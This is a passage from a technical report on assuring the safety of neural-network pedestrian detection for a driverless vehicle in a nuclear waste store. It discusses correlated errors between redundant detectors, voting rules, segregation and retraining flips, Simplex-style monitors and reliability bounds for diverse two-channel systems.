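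When each network misses half of the pedestrians, joint misses can't be much more than twice the number expected if the sensors were independent. The table's highest ratio, 1.8, is therefore not evidence that they are nearly independent. The correlation is a better guide to what would happen with more reliable detectors. If it stayed at 0.16 for two detectors that each miss 1% of people, both would miss the same person about once in 600 encounters instead of once in 10,000. Nobody knows whether it would stay the same, since the rare errors of a good detector may differ in kind from the common errors of a poor one.

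Sensors can also share a gap because of where they are mounted. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) describes tests of a self-driving golf cart whose lidar was supposed to detect obstacles in the camera's blind spot. In one laboratory test, the lidar either failed to detect an obstacle there or measured its distance poorly. The problem had not appeared in simulation.

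The advantage also depends on keeping the results separate. If the team feeds the camera image and the lidar data into one network, the system has two sensors but only one detector. Gottschalk and colleagues note that such a design has to pass the full direct test because it has no separate subsystems to test.

### Why separately trained networks share mistakes

Some failures overlap because the scene is difficult. Like programs written by separate teams, networks fail together when the same inputs are hard for all of them. Cao and colleagues found that when a pedestrian was far away and returned few laser points, both networks missed the person in 82% of cases. A distant pedestrian also occupies few pixels in the camera image, so distance makes detection harder with both sensors.

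The training labels are another source of shared faults. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) cites Bishop's earlier finding that ambiguities and omissions in the specification were important causes of shared faults in conventional programs. The annotators' rule about mostly hidden people is such an omission, and every network trained on their labels learns to ignore a boot behind a package. Changing the architecture doesn't help, and neither does splitting the images into two sets, because the annotators applied the same rule to both.

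Redundant networks may inherit the same gaps from pretraining. Engineers often start from weights that somebody else trained on a large photo collection. If that collection contained few people lying down, two detectors built from those weights could both be poor at detecting people in that position, even if different teams adapted the weights. Networks can also learn the same shortcut independently. Two detectors trained on pictures of people in orange overalls may both come to rely on the colour, whatever their random seeds, and both may then miss a visitor in a grey coat.

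Giving the second network a different task could remove some of these causes. It could learn to mark clear floor in the image instead of detecting people, and the vehicle would stop whenever the floor ahead was not clear. Annotators would label a boot as "not floor" without having to decide whether enough of a person was visible, and they would label a grey coat the same way. The two networks would still share a camera, so a dark aisle or a dirty lens could make both fail. This argument is plausible but largely untested, as none of the studies above measured the overlap between networks that perform different tasks.

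Dividing a task among networks can look like this kind of diversity without providing redundancy. Bloomfield and colleagues gave a model car one network for corners, another for straights, and a third to select which of the two should steer. This performed much better than a single network in early tests, but the third network sometimes selected the wrong steering network. Only one steered at a time, so nothing compensated for the error.

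Retraining a network can change how much its errors overlap with another's. When Bloomfield and colleagues retrained a network that classified internet traffic as clean or hostile, its accuracy rose from 97.7% to 99%. But in the 170,603 test cases, it misclassified 784 that it had previously got right, and these made up nearly half of its roughly 1,700 errors after retraining. The researchers warn that in a vehicle with a camera and a lidar, the new errors might fall on objects that only the camera had previously detected, though they did not test this. The team should measure the overlap again after every retraining, even if the average result improves.

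*Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that mathematically derived limits on error correlations would be desirable, at least for simple models. Without them, engineers have to rely on measurements of particular networks and data.

### Combining boxes and trajectories

After choosing its networks, the team has to combine their outputs. Voting works well when a faulty channel produces something obviously wrong or nothing at all. But Doran and Reif (2020) point out in *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* that most classification networks have no "don't know" output by default. They always give their best guess, so a network that has failed to recognise the input still votes.

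A disagreement between two channels does not show which one is right. The golf cart measured distance with a stereo camera and a lidar, so its developers could not use majority voting without adding a third channel. They chose to trust the lidar more and use the camera as a check, which, as Bloomfield and colleagues note, weakens the benefit of having two channels.

Combining object detectors also requires deciding whether two boxes refer to the same object. Nagao and Machida group boxes that have the same class and overlap by at least half, by the measure used for SMIRK. They then compare three rules, which keep a group if any detector reported it, if at least half did, or if all did. Suppose one detector draws a box around the whole technician, 170 pixels tall, and another draws an equally wide box around only the top 80 pixels. The overlap is 80/170, or 47%, so the boxes form two groups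 with one vote each. Under the unanimous rule, the system reports nobody, even though both detectors found her.

Voting rules can also cancel out the benefit of diversity. Adding four more cameras halved the share of errors common to every view, but under the rule requiring at least half of the votes, the combined detection score fell from 0.52 to 0.37, where 1 is perfect. The side cameras showed objects displaced or partly hidden relative to the centre camera's view, which served as the reference. Combining four detectors worked a little better, scoring 0.61 compared with 0.59 for the best single detector, but adding a fifth reduced the score to 0.56.

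Nagao and Machida treat the share of objects on which at least one detector is right as an upper limit for any voting rule, but a voting rule may not be able to reach that limit in practice. Their measure counts a success when only one of two detectors finds a real person, and also when only one of two raises a false alarm. In both cases, the voter receives a box from one detector and nothing from the other. To reach the limit, it would have to keep the box around the real person and reject the false alarm.

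The transfer vehicle can avoid matching boxes because it only needs a decision to brake, which either detector can make alone. However, this causes more false alarms. The golf cart's distance readings varied so much between images that it sometimes braked for an object at a safe distance, and it then had to stop completely before moving again. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest braking only after several consecutive warnings, but waiting for each extra warning takes time that the vehicle may need to stop.

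Combining the outputs of redundant networks is harder when the vehicle steers. If one network plans a path to the left of a drum and another plans a path to the right, both paths are safe, but their average goes into the drum. A voter could choose one complete path instead, but it would need another way to determine which path is safe.

### Mobileye's two subsystems

The most ambitious argument for diversity among networks comes from Mobileye, a company that develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems. Its aim is to make separate subsystems reliable enough individually that their combination is far safer than a human driver. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) puts numbers on the idea, using Mobileye's model of safe driving:

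| System | Average time between failures |
|---|---|
| Human driver (accidents causing injury) | 50,000 hours |
| Camera subsystem | 10,000 hours |
| Radar and lidar subsystem | 10,000 hours |
| Both subsystems failing together, by multiplication | 100 million hours |
| Goal for the whole sensing system | 10 million hours |

The paper calls the result 10,000 times safer than a human driver, although 100 million hours is only 2,000 times the human figure in the table.

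This approach is attractive because engineers could test each subsystem separately. To support a claim of one failure in 10,000 hours with 95% confidence, a subsystem must run for about 30,000 hours without a failure. A hundred cars driving eight hours a day would finish in under six weeks. Directly testing the goal of one failure in 10 million hours would take the same cars about a century.

Mobileye's argument does not need perfect independence. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), the paper that introduced its safety model, asks only for approximate independence:

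P(both fail) ≤ c · p₁ · p₂

where c is a constant that allows for some overlap. The paper considers three subsystems that decide by majority. The majority is wrong only if at least two are wrong, and there are three possible pairs, so if each subsystem fails with probability p, the chance is at most 3cp². The two-subsystem design also has a margin. Since the product is ten times better than the goal, c could be as high as 10.

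There are good physical reasons to expect little overlap. Radar works well in bad weather but can react to irrelevant metal objects, whereas a camera has trouble with weather but not with metal. Fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar, but the 2017 paper argues that they cause opposite mistakes. A camera may miss an object in fog, while a lidar may report a "ghost" because particles in the air reflect its light. A ghost causes unnecessary braking, but it doesn't hide a person. This argument holds as long as fog only adds ghosts. If fog also weakens the reflection from a real person, both subsystems can miss her. The street data of Cao and colleagues can't settle the question because it has no weather attributes, but it shows that distance makes both kinds of sensor miss people.

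Another objection is that multiplying 10,000 hours by 10,000 hours gives hours squared, and converting that into a time between failures requires an assumption about how long each failure lasts. Two independent subsystems would fail together about once in 50 million hours if each failure lasts an hour, and about once in 18 billion hours if each lasts ten seconds. The multiplication is therefore conservative for short failures, provided that the failures are independent.

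The argument therefore depends on the size of c. If each subsystem fails in 1 hour out of 10,000, c = 10 means that the radar and lidar subsystem may share only 1 in 1,000 of the camera subsystem's failures. This limits the correlation to about 0.0009. The lowest correlation in the table for cameras and lidar was 0.16, more than a hundred times higher. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Mobileye because Cao and colleagues counted misses in single images, including objects that posed no danger, whereas a subsystem fails only if it goes wrong for long enough to make the car drive unsafely. But the gap is so large that Mobileye needs direct evidence of a much lower correlation in its own subsystems.

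That evidence is expensive. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that showing the correlation to be low enough takes about

N ≈ z² ÷ p_tol

joint tests, where p_tol is the tolerable failure probability of the whole system and z² is between 2.7 and 13.8, depending on the confidence required. This is about as many as testing the whole system directly. They also show how sensitive the saving is. In their most favourable estimate, demonstrating that a car's perception is safer than a human driver takes 1.5 trillion labelled images. With two independent subsystems it takes 52 million, but with a correlation of only 0.01 it takes 37 billion.

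The design is still worthwhile without the multiplication. If the radar and lidar subsystem shares 1 in 20 of the camera subsystem's failures, the two subsystems would fail together once in 200,000 hours. That is far short of 10 million hours but still four times the human figure.

### The nuclear regulators' position

In their 2024 paper, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, UK Office for Nuclear Regulation and US Nuclear Regulatory Commission name diversity, redundancy, separation and segregation as proven ways to manage risk, and consider them "likely to remain applicable for AI systems". These measures are meant to provide several independent layers of defence, so that safety never relies exclusively on one. The regulators also warn that AI systems installed at several reactor sites could fail from a common cause. Similarly, if ten waste stores used the same camera network and it failed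 to detect a visitor in a grey coat, that visitor would be at risk in any of them.

The measurements support the regulators in principle, since two different detectors miss fewer people than one, and two different sensors usually do better still. But the regulators do not say how much reliability a team may claim for such a pair, and two networks that share most of their errors can hardly count as independent layers. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore recommend using diversity to reduce the trust needed in any one learned component, without assuming that failures are independent. They want the correlation estimated from experimental data where possible.

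The transfer vehicle's team can avoid estimating the correlation by testing its two networks together as one channel. If at least one network detects the person in each of 2,995 representative encounters, the team can claim with 95% confidence that the pair fails at most once in 1,000 encounters, however much the networks' errors overlap. That takes about a month of staged tests. A pair like the one in the worked case, where both networks miss the same person once in 200 encounters, would fail about 15 times during those tests. Demonstrating the failure rate of 1 in 10,000 that made a second network attractive would take ten months of tests without a joint miss.

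## Segregation between and within learned components

A second channel is useful only if a fault in the first cannot disable it too. Segregation is the physical, electrical or logical separation that stops a fault in one part from spreading to another. It cannot protect against a flaw that both parts share, as when two computers in separate rooms run the same faulty interlock program.

Suppose the team now adds a second output to the vehicle's camera network to read the printed labels on equipment in the aisles, so that the operator's screen can show where the vehicle is. A misread label seems harmless compared with a missed person, so the team wants to be sure that label reading cannot interfere with person detection.

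### Rooms, links and partitions

Distance is the simplest form of segregation. If two pumps are in different rooms and have separate power supplies, one fire or one blown fuse will not stop both. A one-way data link lets a system send information without receiving any. For example, the interlock could report its state to the operator's screen through an optical fibre with a transmitter at the interlock's end and only a receiver at the screen's. No electronic fault in the screen could then travel back to the brake.

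Programs on the same computer need another kind of separation. An operating system that follows ARINC 653, an aviation standard, divides the computer's memory and processor time into partitions. Suppose the interlock shares a processor with a program that logs journeys. The schedule repeats every 50 milliseconds, with 10 reserved for the interlock and 30 for the logger. If the logger gets stuck in a loop, the operating system interrupts it when its time is up, and the interlock still runs on schedule. If the logger tries to write to the interlock's memory, the hardware blocks it.

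ISO 26262 calls the corresponding property freedom from interference, which means that no failure can cascade from one element to another and violate a safety requirement. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) lists three measures that provide it: memory protection, a watchdog that checks the order and duration of tasks, and protection of messages between control units. Without this separation, the team has to develop all the software on a control unit to the highest integrity level that any of it needs.

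These measures protect a message from corruption but don't check whether it is true. If the camera's network misses a technician and reports an empty aisle, the report can still reach the brake controller on time and intact.

### Two outputs from one network

The camera's two outputs share most of their layers:

h = f(x; θ)

person output = g_P(h; φ_P)

label output = g_L(h; φ_L)

Here x is the image, θ the shared weights, and φ_P and φ_L the weights that belong to only one output. A partition would have to keep the two functions' weights apart, but both use θ. By the logic of ISO 26262, the whole network then has to meet the integrity level for person detection, and so do the images and code that the team uses to train it to read labels.

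Once the weights are fixed, reading a label doesn't change them. The interference happens during training, when each step moves the shared weights to reduce both losses:

θ ← θ − η(∇L_P + λ∇L_L)

L_P and L_L are the losses for people and labels, ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ, and λ is the importance given to labels. For a small step, the label term changes the person loss by about

ΔL_P ≈ −ηλ(∇L_P · ∇L_L)

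Learning to read labels improves person detection if the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, and worsens it if they point in opposing directions.

*DriveFoundry* (2026) presents sharing as an advantage. It describes a driving model from Xiaomi in which five tasks have separate interfaces but all update one backbone, the large shared part of the network. On the road, a fast path uses the backbone without running all the tasks that helped to train it, so it benefits from those tasks with no extra computation. In the waste store, the same arrangement would mean that switching off the label reader could not undo the effect of its training on person detection.

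Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RMT-PPAD*, measured the effect of sharing on three driving tasks. They used 10,000 street images for training and 2,000 for testing:

| Design | Vehicles found | Detection score (mAP50) | Drivable area | Lane-line accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate network for each task | 92.1% | 77.5% | 91.0% | 85.3% |
| One network for all three | 92.4% | 76.9% | 91.0% | 83.6% |
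| One network with task adapters | 92.1% | 78.3% | 91.3% | 84.1% |

The detection score reflects both false alarms and missed vehicles. Task adapters are small additional layers that adjust the shared values for each task. They reduced conflicts between the gradients of different tasks, which were frequent without them. The differences in the table are small enough that the random seed may explain some of them, so sharing does not seem to reduce performance much on these tasks.

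Less similar tasks may conflict more. *UV-M3TL* (2026) reports that combining tasks about the driver with tasks about the road typically causes severe negative transfer, in which joint training worsens performance on at least one task. Person detection and label reading at least use the same camera, but label reading depends on fine printed detail that the person detector should mostly ignore.

Some designs separate the early layers of a network. *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (Kirchner et al., 2026) proposes a separate encoder for each kind of sensor data. It compares this separation to the independence that ISO 26262 requires of redundant subsystems, and the layer that combines the encoders' results to hardware voting. Separate encoders may well help when one sensor fails. But every later layer depends on the combined result, and unlike with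 a conventional voter, a reviewer can't find a rule in the weights that guarantees the network will ignore a faulty encoder.

### Updates that break working cases

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, call a test image a negative flip if the old network classified it correctly and the new one gets it wrong. A positive flip is the reverse. As shares of all test images,

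new error rate = old error rate + negative flips − positive flips

Networks with similar error rates are not necessarily interchangeable. Yan and colleagues trained the same design twice on ImageNet and got error rates of 30.24% and 30.29%, but replacing the first network with the second would have caused negative flips (correct classifications becoming wrong) on 6.44% of the test images.

Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, studied an update that is more like adding a label reader. They started with a network that recognised 500 ImageNet categories and trained replacements to recognise 1,000. These are the results on the original 500, with positive flips calculated from the equation above:

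| Network | Error rate | Negative flips | Positive flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.55% | | |
| Replacement of the same design | 28.40% | 9.15% | 6.30% |
| Larger replacement | 22.32% | 6.14% | 9.37% |

The larger network would pass a review based only on its error rate, even though it misclassified about 1,500 of the 25,000 test images that the original had classified correctly. *MUSCLE* (2024) also found errors of this kind, called negative flips, in updates of language models, and found more of them when the update brought a smaller improvement.

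Engineers can reduce negative flips by training the new network to imitate the old one, especially on inputs the old one got right. In the experiment with two copies of the same design, this reduced negative flips from 6.44% to 2.35% and left the error rate almost unchanged. Averaging the outputs of many networks reduced them to 1.70%, but used 187 million parameters instead of 12 million.

For the camera, suppose the site introduces a new label design and the team retrains the shared network. The number of people missed in the 4,000 test images falls from 108 to 96, but the update could have corrected 52 misses and introduced 40 new ones. If most of the new misses are of people kneeling at one workstation, the vehicle has become more dangerous there. The team can find such cases easily by comparing the two networks image by image. The label change also requires the team to repeat the 299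 staged encounters behind its claim of 1 failure in 100 demands.

### Frozen layers and separate networks

One remedy is to freeze the shared layers and the person output, then train only the label output. If nothing else changes, person detection can't change either. The freeze must also include the running averages in any normalisation layers, which training software may update even when the weights are fixed. The team can check this by running the old and new versions on the same computer and confirming that the person output is identical to the last digit for every test image.

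Freezing only the shared layers does not protect existing outputs from retraining. Ricci and colleagues took a network pretrained on ImageNet and retrained only its final layer, first for 50 categories of small photos and then for 100. The error rate on the original 50 rose from 13.28% to 19.44%, and 7.08% of their images went from correctly to incorrectly classified (negative flips). The final layer had to choose one answer from all the categories, so it could assign images from an old category to a new one. The person output therefore needs its own frozen final layers, and the network must not have to choose between "person" and "label". The drawback is that the label reader must use the features the shared layers learned for detecting people, which may lack the detail needed to read small print.

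Separate networks avoid that compromise but need more computing. Wang and colleagues' joint network processed 32.6 images a second on a powerful desktop graphics card, just above the 30 that most cameras supply. If three separate networks each took as long as the joint one, the card could run all three on only about 11 images a second. A car at 30 metres per second would travel almost 3 metres between images, but the transfer vehicle would move only 9 centimetres. The label reader could process one image a second because labels stay still.

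| Design | Can label training change person detection? | Check after a label update | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, trained jointly | Yes | Repeat the person tests | Repeated testing |
| Shared layers and person output frozen | No | Confirm identical person outputs | Possibly poorer label reading |
| Two networks in separate partitions | No | Confirm that the person network's file and its timing are unchanged | More computing |
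| Two networks on separate computers | No | Confirm that the person network's file is unchanged | A second computer |

The last two designs provide segregation that the team can check by conventional means, and they have few drawbacks in a slow vehicle. Partitions need some care because programs on different processor cores can still delay each other by competing for memory access.

### Separate computers, common training

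Separate computers do not separate the material and tools used to produce the networks. Two networks that detect the same people may share any of these flaws:

| Shared item | Possible flaw | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Nobody wears a grey coat | A second collection, planned by different people |
| Labelling rules | Annotators skip mostly hidden people | A different rule or task for the second network |
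| Pretrained weights | The original collection shows few people lying down | Weights from a different collection |
| Training software | The image loader silently discards dark pictures | Different software, or a count of images by brightness after loading |

Testing might also miss the fault in the image loader. If the team prepares its test images with the same software, the test set will contain no dark pictures either, and both networks may pass.

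Segregation can stop some faults from spreading during development. If an annotator renumbers the image files for the label project, the boxes drawn around people may be attached to the wrong pictures. The team can prevent this by keeping a read-only copy of the person data, although the copy will preserve any mistakes already in it.

The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, UK Office for Nuclear Regulation and US Nuclear Regulatory Commission suggest starting from existing nuclear standards such as IEC 60880, which covers the tools used to develop safety software. It matters whether a tool can introduce a fault or miss an existing one, and whether engineers can check its output by other means. They can check the image loader's output by counting, but may have no comparable check for pretrained weights from an outside supplier. The regulators also warn about moving a model to a new setting,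 such as using a fire detector trained in an auxiliary building to monitor a room with safety equipment.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes adapting one foundation model into a Driver that plans the car's movements, a Simulator that tests the Driver and a Critic that looks for poor driving. Improving the foundation model can therefore improve all three. But if it represents some kind of pedestrian badly, the Driver might miss the person, the Simulator might never generate a realistic example and the Critic might not flag the mistake. Waymo also uses records from real driving and a separate onboard layer that checks the Driver's planned path. These safeguards help to the extent that they don't depend on the same faulty representation.

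### Influence through the operator

The label reader has no connection to the brake, but even as a separate network it can affect safety through the operator, who uses the screen to decide whether a technician may enter an aisle. If the label reader mistakes a label in aisle 8 for one in aisle 3, the operator could believe that aisle 8 is clear and let a technician in while the vehicle is moving there.

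If the operator approves 500 entries a year and 1 in 100 is a mistake of this kind, people enter the vehicle's path fifteen times a year instead of ten. With the detectors' failure rates unchanged, the expected collision rate rises from one in 10,000 years to about one in 6,700. But a dirty lens could cause both the misread label and a missed person. If the camera channel fails on half of the five extra demands, and the interlock still fails on 1 in 1,000, the expected number of collisions a year is

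10 × 0.00001 + 5 × 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.0026

or about one in 385 years. Separate networks would not prevent this, because both use the same lens.

People may also stop checking a system that is usually right. The three regulators warn that such complacency can make a person an ineffective backup to AI. Reactor operators can trust their instruments partly because they know the logic behind them and can compare one with another. Adelard expects that operators of AI systems may have to supervise them and diagnose their failures as they emerge. Diagnosing a failure is difficult if the screen shows only "aisle 3".

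The regulators suggest displaying uncertainty, raising an alarm when performance is doubtful and training operators to recognise AI failures. In the store, the screen could also show the photograph of the label. It would be better to require a second source for the vehicle's position, such as a conventional wheel counter, before anyone enters an aisle. The operator could then check the network's output against that source, as a reactor operator can.

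### Modular and end-to-end driving

The nuclear regulators also favor building AI from smaller modules with well-defined functions because engineers can isolate an error in one module and trace a fault to its cause. If the vehicle fails to stop for a technician, an engineer can check the boxes that the person network produced. A missing box suggests a fault in the network, while a correct box suggests a fault in the conventional program that should have demanded the brake. She can't trace a missing box to a particular weight, but she knows which module to investigate and which requirement it failed. She would have no boxes to check if one network turned images directly into brake commands.

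An error in one module can spread to later ones even if it can be located. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026), a narrative review, gives the example of a misread traffic light that leads a later module to plan a dangerous path. Modules can also lose useful information, as when a detector passes on only a box and a category and leaves out the rest of the scene. End-to-end systems avoid fixed interfaces between modules by learning the whole task of turning sensor data into driving commands.

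Much of the car industry is moving toward end-to-end learning. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) argues that this approach is displacing modular designs, and predicts broad commercial use of supervised versions in 2026 and 2027. Those versions rely on a human supervisor, who may become complacent. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, said the company's earlier modular approach was "so much easier to debug", according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Tesla abandoned it because human values proved hard to write as code.

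Waymo's head of onboard software disagrees, telling Axios that purely end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety standard at its scale (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). Waymo's 200 million driverless miles give this claim some weight, but Axios notes that stricter standards would also benefit Waymo because of its long head start.

Waymo's design is a hybrid. Its foundation model produces objects and road features that engineers can inspect, but training signals pass through the whole model. These intermediate results can therefore help engineers locate a fault, although retraining to correct it may change other parts of the model. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) also describes a combination of the two approaches that engineers could still interpret and debug. It predicts that current methods of approving modules separately will reach their limits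 in fully autonomous vehicles, but presents them as a basis for extended methods.

Another hybrid keeps a separate system alongside the learned one. NVIDIA describes software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA in which an end-to-end system does the main driving and a parallel "classical safety stack" adds redundancy and limits. The transfer vehicle has a simpler version, with the interlock beside the camera. It has much less reason than a car to merge its functions, since stopping for a person and reading a label don't require a shared plan. The team can give each function its own network and leave the person detector untouched when the labels change.

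## Limits and monitors built without learning

Engineers can trace every line of the interlock's code because it brakes for any nearby object and needs no definition of a person. They can similarly protect people from a neural network's mistakes by adding a simple conventional part that limits the network's effects or takes over from it. They then trace the safety requirement to that part instead of trying to show that the network is right.

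### The Simplex architecture

The computer scientist Lui Sha described a well-known form of this design, the Simplex architecture, in 2001. *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a University of Illinois slide set based on Sha's slides, shows its three parts: a complex subsystem that performs well but is less reliable, a simple fallback that performs less well but is highly reliable, and a safety check that determines when to switch to the fallback. Crenshaw (2008) describes Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms to keep the safety of one and gain the features of the other.

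Suppose that a neural network chose the transfer vehicle's speed, because it had learned to save time on each trip. The fallback is the brake. From 1 metre per second the vehicle needs 3 metres to stop. It covers 0.3 metres before the brake engages and 2.7 metres while braking. Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so at speed v the vehicle needs

d = 0.3v + 2.7v²

metres. The safety check compares d with the scanner's reading and applies the brake when the nearest object is that close. Since the check runs every 50 milliseconds, and the vehicle can travel 5 centimetres in that time, the team adds at least 5 centimetres to d. However badly the network chooses, the vehicle then stops short of any stationary object that the scanner detects in time. The requirement traces to a formula, a speed sensor, a scanner and a brake, and to none of the network's weights.

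The check has to act while the fallback can still succeed. If it acted only when the vehicle was 1 metre from a person at full speed, it would be too late, because the brake needs 3 metres to stop the vehicle. Simplex also requires a fallback that works without the network. The vehicle can use its brake because it is safe when stationary, but an aircraft in flight would need a simple backup that could keep it flying.

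*Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's presentation of Sha's article, attributes the gain in reliability to the simple core rather than to the degree of diversity. With two neural networks, the gain depended on how many misses they shared. In Simplex, the network can fail any number of times without causing a collision, provided that the check and the fallback work.

### Tolerating, catching or outweighing a failure

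Adelard sets out three claims that could justify using an AI component despite its failures. Most real systems would need a mixture, because different hazards need different justifications.

The first claim is that the system can tolerate the failure, because no output of the component can lead to a hazard. The output may have natural limits, as a 16-bit number does, or conventional software may cap it. A mechanical stop can also keep a valve from opening too far. Such limits work for simple outputs, such as control settings within a range where every combination is safe, or for a robot that can't leave an enclosed space or do any harm inside it. But Adelard points out that a random number generator would be just as safe within the same limits, so the team still has to show that the AI does something useful.

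The second claim is that other equipment or people will prevent the hazard. This depends on whether they can detect the failure. In Adelard's risk grading, the camera would drop from high risk to medium if they could easily detect its failure.

The third claim is that the AI removes a greater risk than it adds. UK safety law requires operators to reduce risks to as low as reasonably practicable, so the team has to compare the AI with the alternatives. A driverless vehicle, for example, spares a driver some radiation exposure. But Adelard warns that recovering from a failure can be more dangerous than the original task. If the camera raises so many false alarms that an operator has to keep walking into the aisles to reset the vehicle, the site may lose much of the safety it gained by removing the driver.

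### What a monitor can measure

For the second claim, Adelard distinguishes three kinds of automatic monitor:

| Monitor | What it measures | Example in the waste store | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Whether the surroundings and inputs are within the operational design domain | A light meter in the aisle | Many relevant conditions are hard to measure |
| Health | The network's internal state | A confidence score | The score depends on the network |
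| Behaviour | The network's outputs and their effects | A speed limiter | A safe limit may remove much of the benefit |

A light meter can measure whether an aisle is bright enough for the camera, but no instrument measures whether a visitor's coat resembles the clothes in the training images. Engineers can train a second model to detect unfamiliar images, but that model depends on the same data and can share the network's errors. Adelard advises against relying heavily on such detectors at present. It suggests restricting operation to conditions that a conventional monitor can check, or changing the surroundings, for example by installing lights and monitoring them. The narrowest rule would allow only inputs that the team has already tested, but that would waste the network's ability to handle new ones.

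A more basic problem with health monitors is that a network can pass their checks and still be wrong. A monitor may use a confidence score that the network is trained to output, calculate a score from the strength of the network's output, or check whether the output stays the same when the image changes slightly. A network that misses a kneeling technician in every version of the image would pass the last check. Adelard warns against treating these scores as probabilities or using them in reliability calculations.

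A behaviour monitor needs a boundary and must detect that the system is approaching it early enough to act. Adelard separates the region in which the system is safe from the region in which the AI works well, and wants normal operation to stay inside both. Engineers can often calculate the safe region, as with stopping distance, but the region in which the AI works well is harder to define because a network may fail on isolated inputs well inside it. A monitor should therefore keep the system inside the safe region without assuming that the network works well there.

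### Why a monitor cannot check every answer

If a conventional program could check whether each of the camera's outputs was correct, the team could use that program instead of the network. Adelard therefore thinks a conventional system is unlikely to provide redundancy for an AI component, and expects the component to hand over to a person instead if it fails. A handover would be little help in the three seconds before a collision.

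Adelard's pessimism applies to duplicating the network's own task. The interlock is a conventional channel that can stop the vehicle when the camera fails, but it does not do the camera's job, because it brakes for a drum as readily as for a person. The safety function above the network's task is often simpler, and here it requires only that the vehicle stop in time. Adelard also accepts that an existing conventional system can support the use of AI where the AI only improves on that system.

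A monitor can therefore check consequences, such as speed and distance, without judging the network's answers. The cost is that a limit tight enough to prevent harm also restricts the vehicle when nobody is in danger. For a trip along an invented 60-metre aisle:

| Speed limit | Stopping distance | Time for the trip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 3 m | 1 minute |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.83 m | 2 minutes |
| 0.3 m/s | 0.33 m | 3 minutes 20 seconds |
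| 0.1 m/s | 0.06 m | 10 minutes |

For some tasks, an answer is much easier to check than to find. A short program can confirm that a list is in order and has lost no entries, however complicated the program that sorted it. Adelard's examples are an AI-generated engineering design, which engineers can test in a conventional model, and a planned sequence of actions, which they can first try on a digital twin (a computer model of the plant). An AI can still be useful when most of its designs fail the test, because engineers need only one good design and can discard the rest.

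A program can check a proposed route for the transfer vehicle against a map and reject it if it passes through a stack of packages. Person detection has no such simple check, because confirming that an image contains nobody is as hard as looking for somebody in it.

### A channel that might never fail

Two channels with known failure probabilities can fail on the same demands, so engineers can't simply multiply those probabilities. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes a case in which multiplication is valid. The idea came from the Sizewell B nuclear power station, whose main protection system had about 100,000 lines of code, too many to claim it was free of faults. The plant's second system was hardwired and simple enough that such a claim might be plausible.

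Littlewood and Rushby call a channel perfect if it will never fail, however long it operates. Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel A fails on a demand, and p_B the probability that the simple channel B is not perfect. If either channel can bring the system to a safe state, then

P(system fails on a demand) ≤ p_A × p_B

The system fails only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. In the worst case, an imperfect B fails every time A does, so the system fails whenever A fails and B is imperfect. Whether B is imperfect does not vary between demands, so knowing it doesn't change the probability that A fails on a given demand. The probability that A fails can therefore be multiplied by the probability that B is imperfect, even if some demands are much harder than others.

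Suppose that the camera channel fails on 1 demand in 100, and that the interlock has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect. The bound is

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

or 1 in 10,000. To picture what this means, imagine 100 sites that build their interlocks in the same way. Ninety-nine of the interlocks never fail. In the worst case, the last one fails whenever its camera does, so that vehicle fails on 1 demand in 100. The figure of 1 in 10,000 is an average over all the sites, and no single vehicle has it.

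### Testing the conditions

The bound depends heavily on the definition of perfection. Littlewood and Rushby define it by the critical safety property, which the whole channel, including its sensors, must satisfy. Even if a proof shows that the interlock's code implements LLR-31 correctly, the scanner still misses some people who are mostly hidden behind packages. The team therefore knows that the interlock is imperfect at stopping for people, so p_B is 1 and the bound is the camera's own 1 in 100. To benefit from the bound, the team has to give the simple channel a safety property that it could satisfy without exception.

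The two channels may also share a flaw, such as a misunderstood requirement. Littlewood and Rushby add a term C for this, which gives approximately

P(system fails on a demand) ≤ C + p_A × p_B

They suggest 1 in 100,000 as a plausible and cautious value for C, which alone would use up the vehicle's whole target. Their example combines this value with a 1 in 1,000 chance that A fails and a 1 in 100 chance that B is imperfect, for a total of about 1 in 50,000. They leave out hardware failures, so a shared brake relay would need a separate calculation.

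Littlewood and Rushby also use C to account for dependence between an assessor's estimates of p_A and p_B. The multiplication is valid once both values are known, but she can only estimate them, and one estimate may influence the other. If the camera does badly in tests, she may wonder whether the team understood the requirement, and then doubt the interlock too. Littlewood and Rushby also report an alternative by Littlewood and Povyakalo, "multiply the claims and add the doubts", in which 95% confidence in each figure gives at least 90% confidence in their product. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later returned to dependent beliefs in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* and extended the approach to a "quasi-perfect" channel.

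Estimating p_B is also difficult. Littlewood and Rushby consider values from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 credible for simple, formally verified software, but admit that nobody has experience in assessing them. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* proposes using the operating record of similar earlier systems. One observed failure refutes the claim of perfection, and Littlewood and Rushby would then require the team to replace the whole channel.

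### How further training can weaken a monitor

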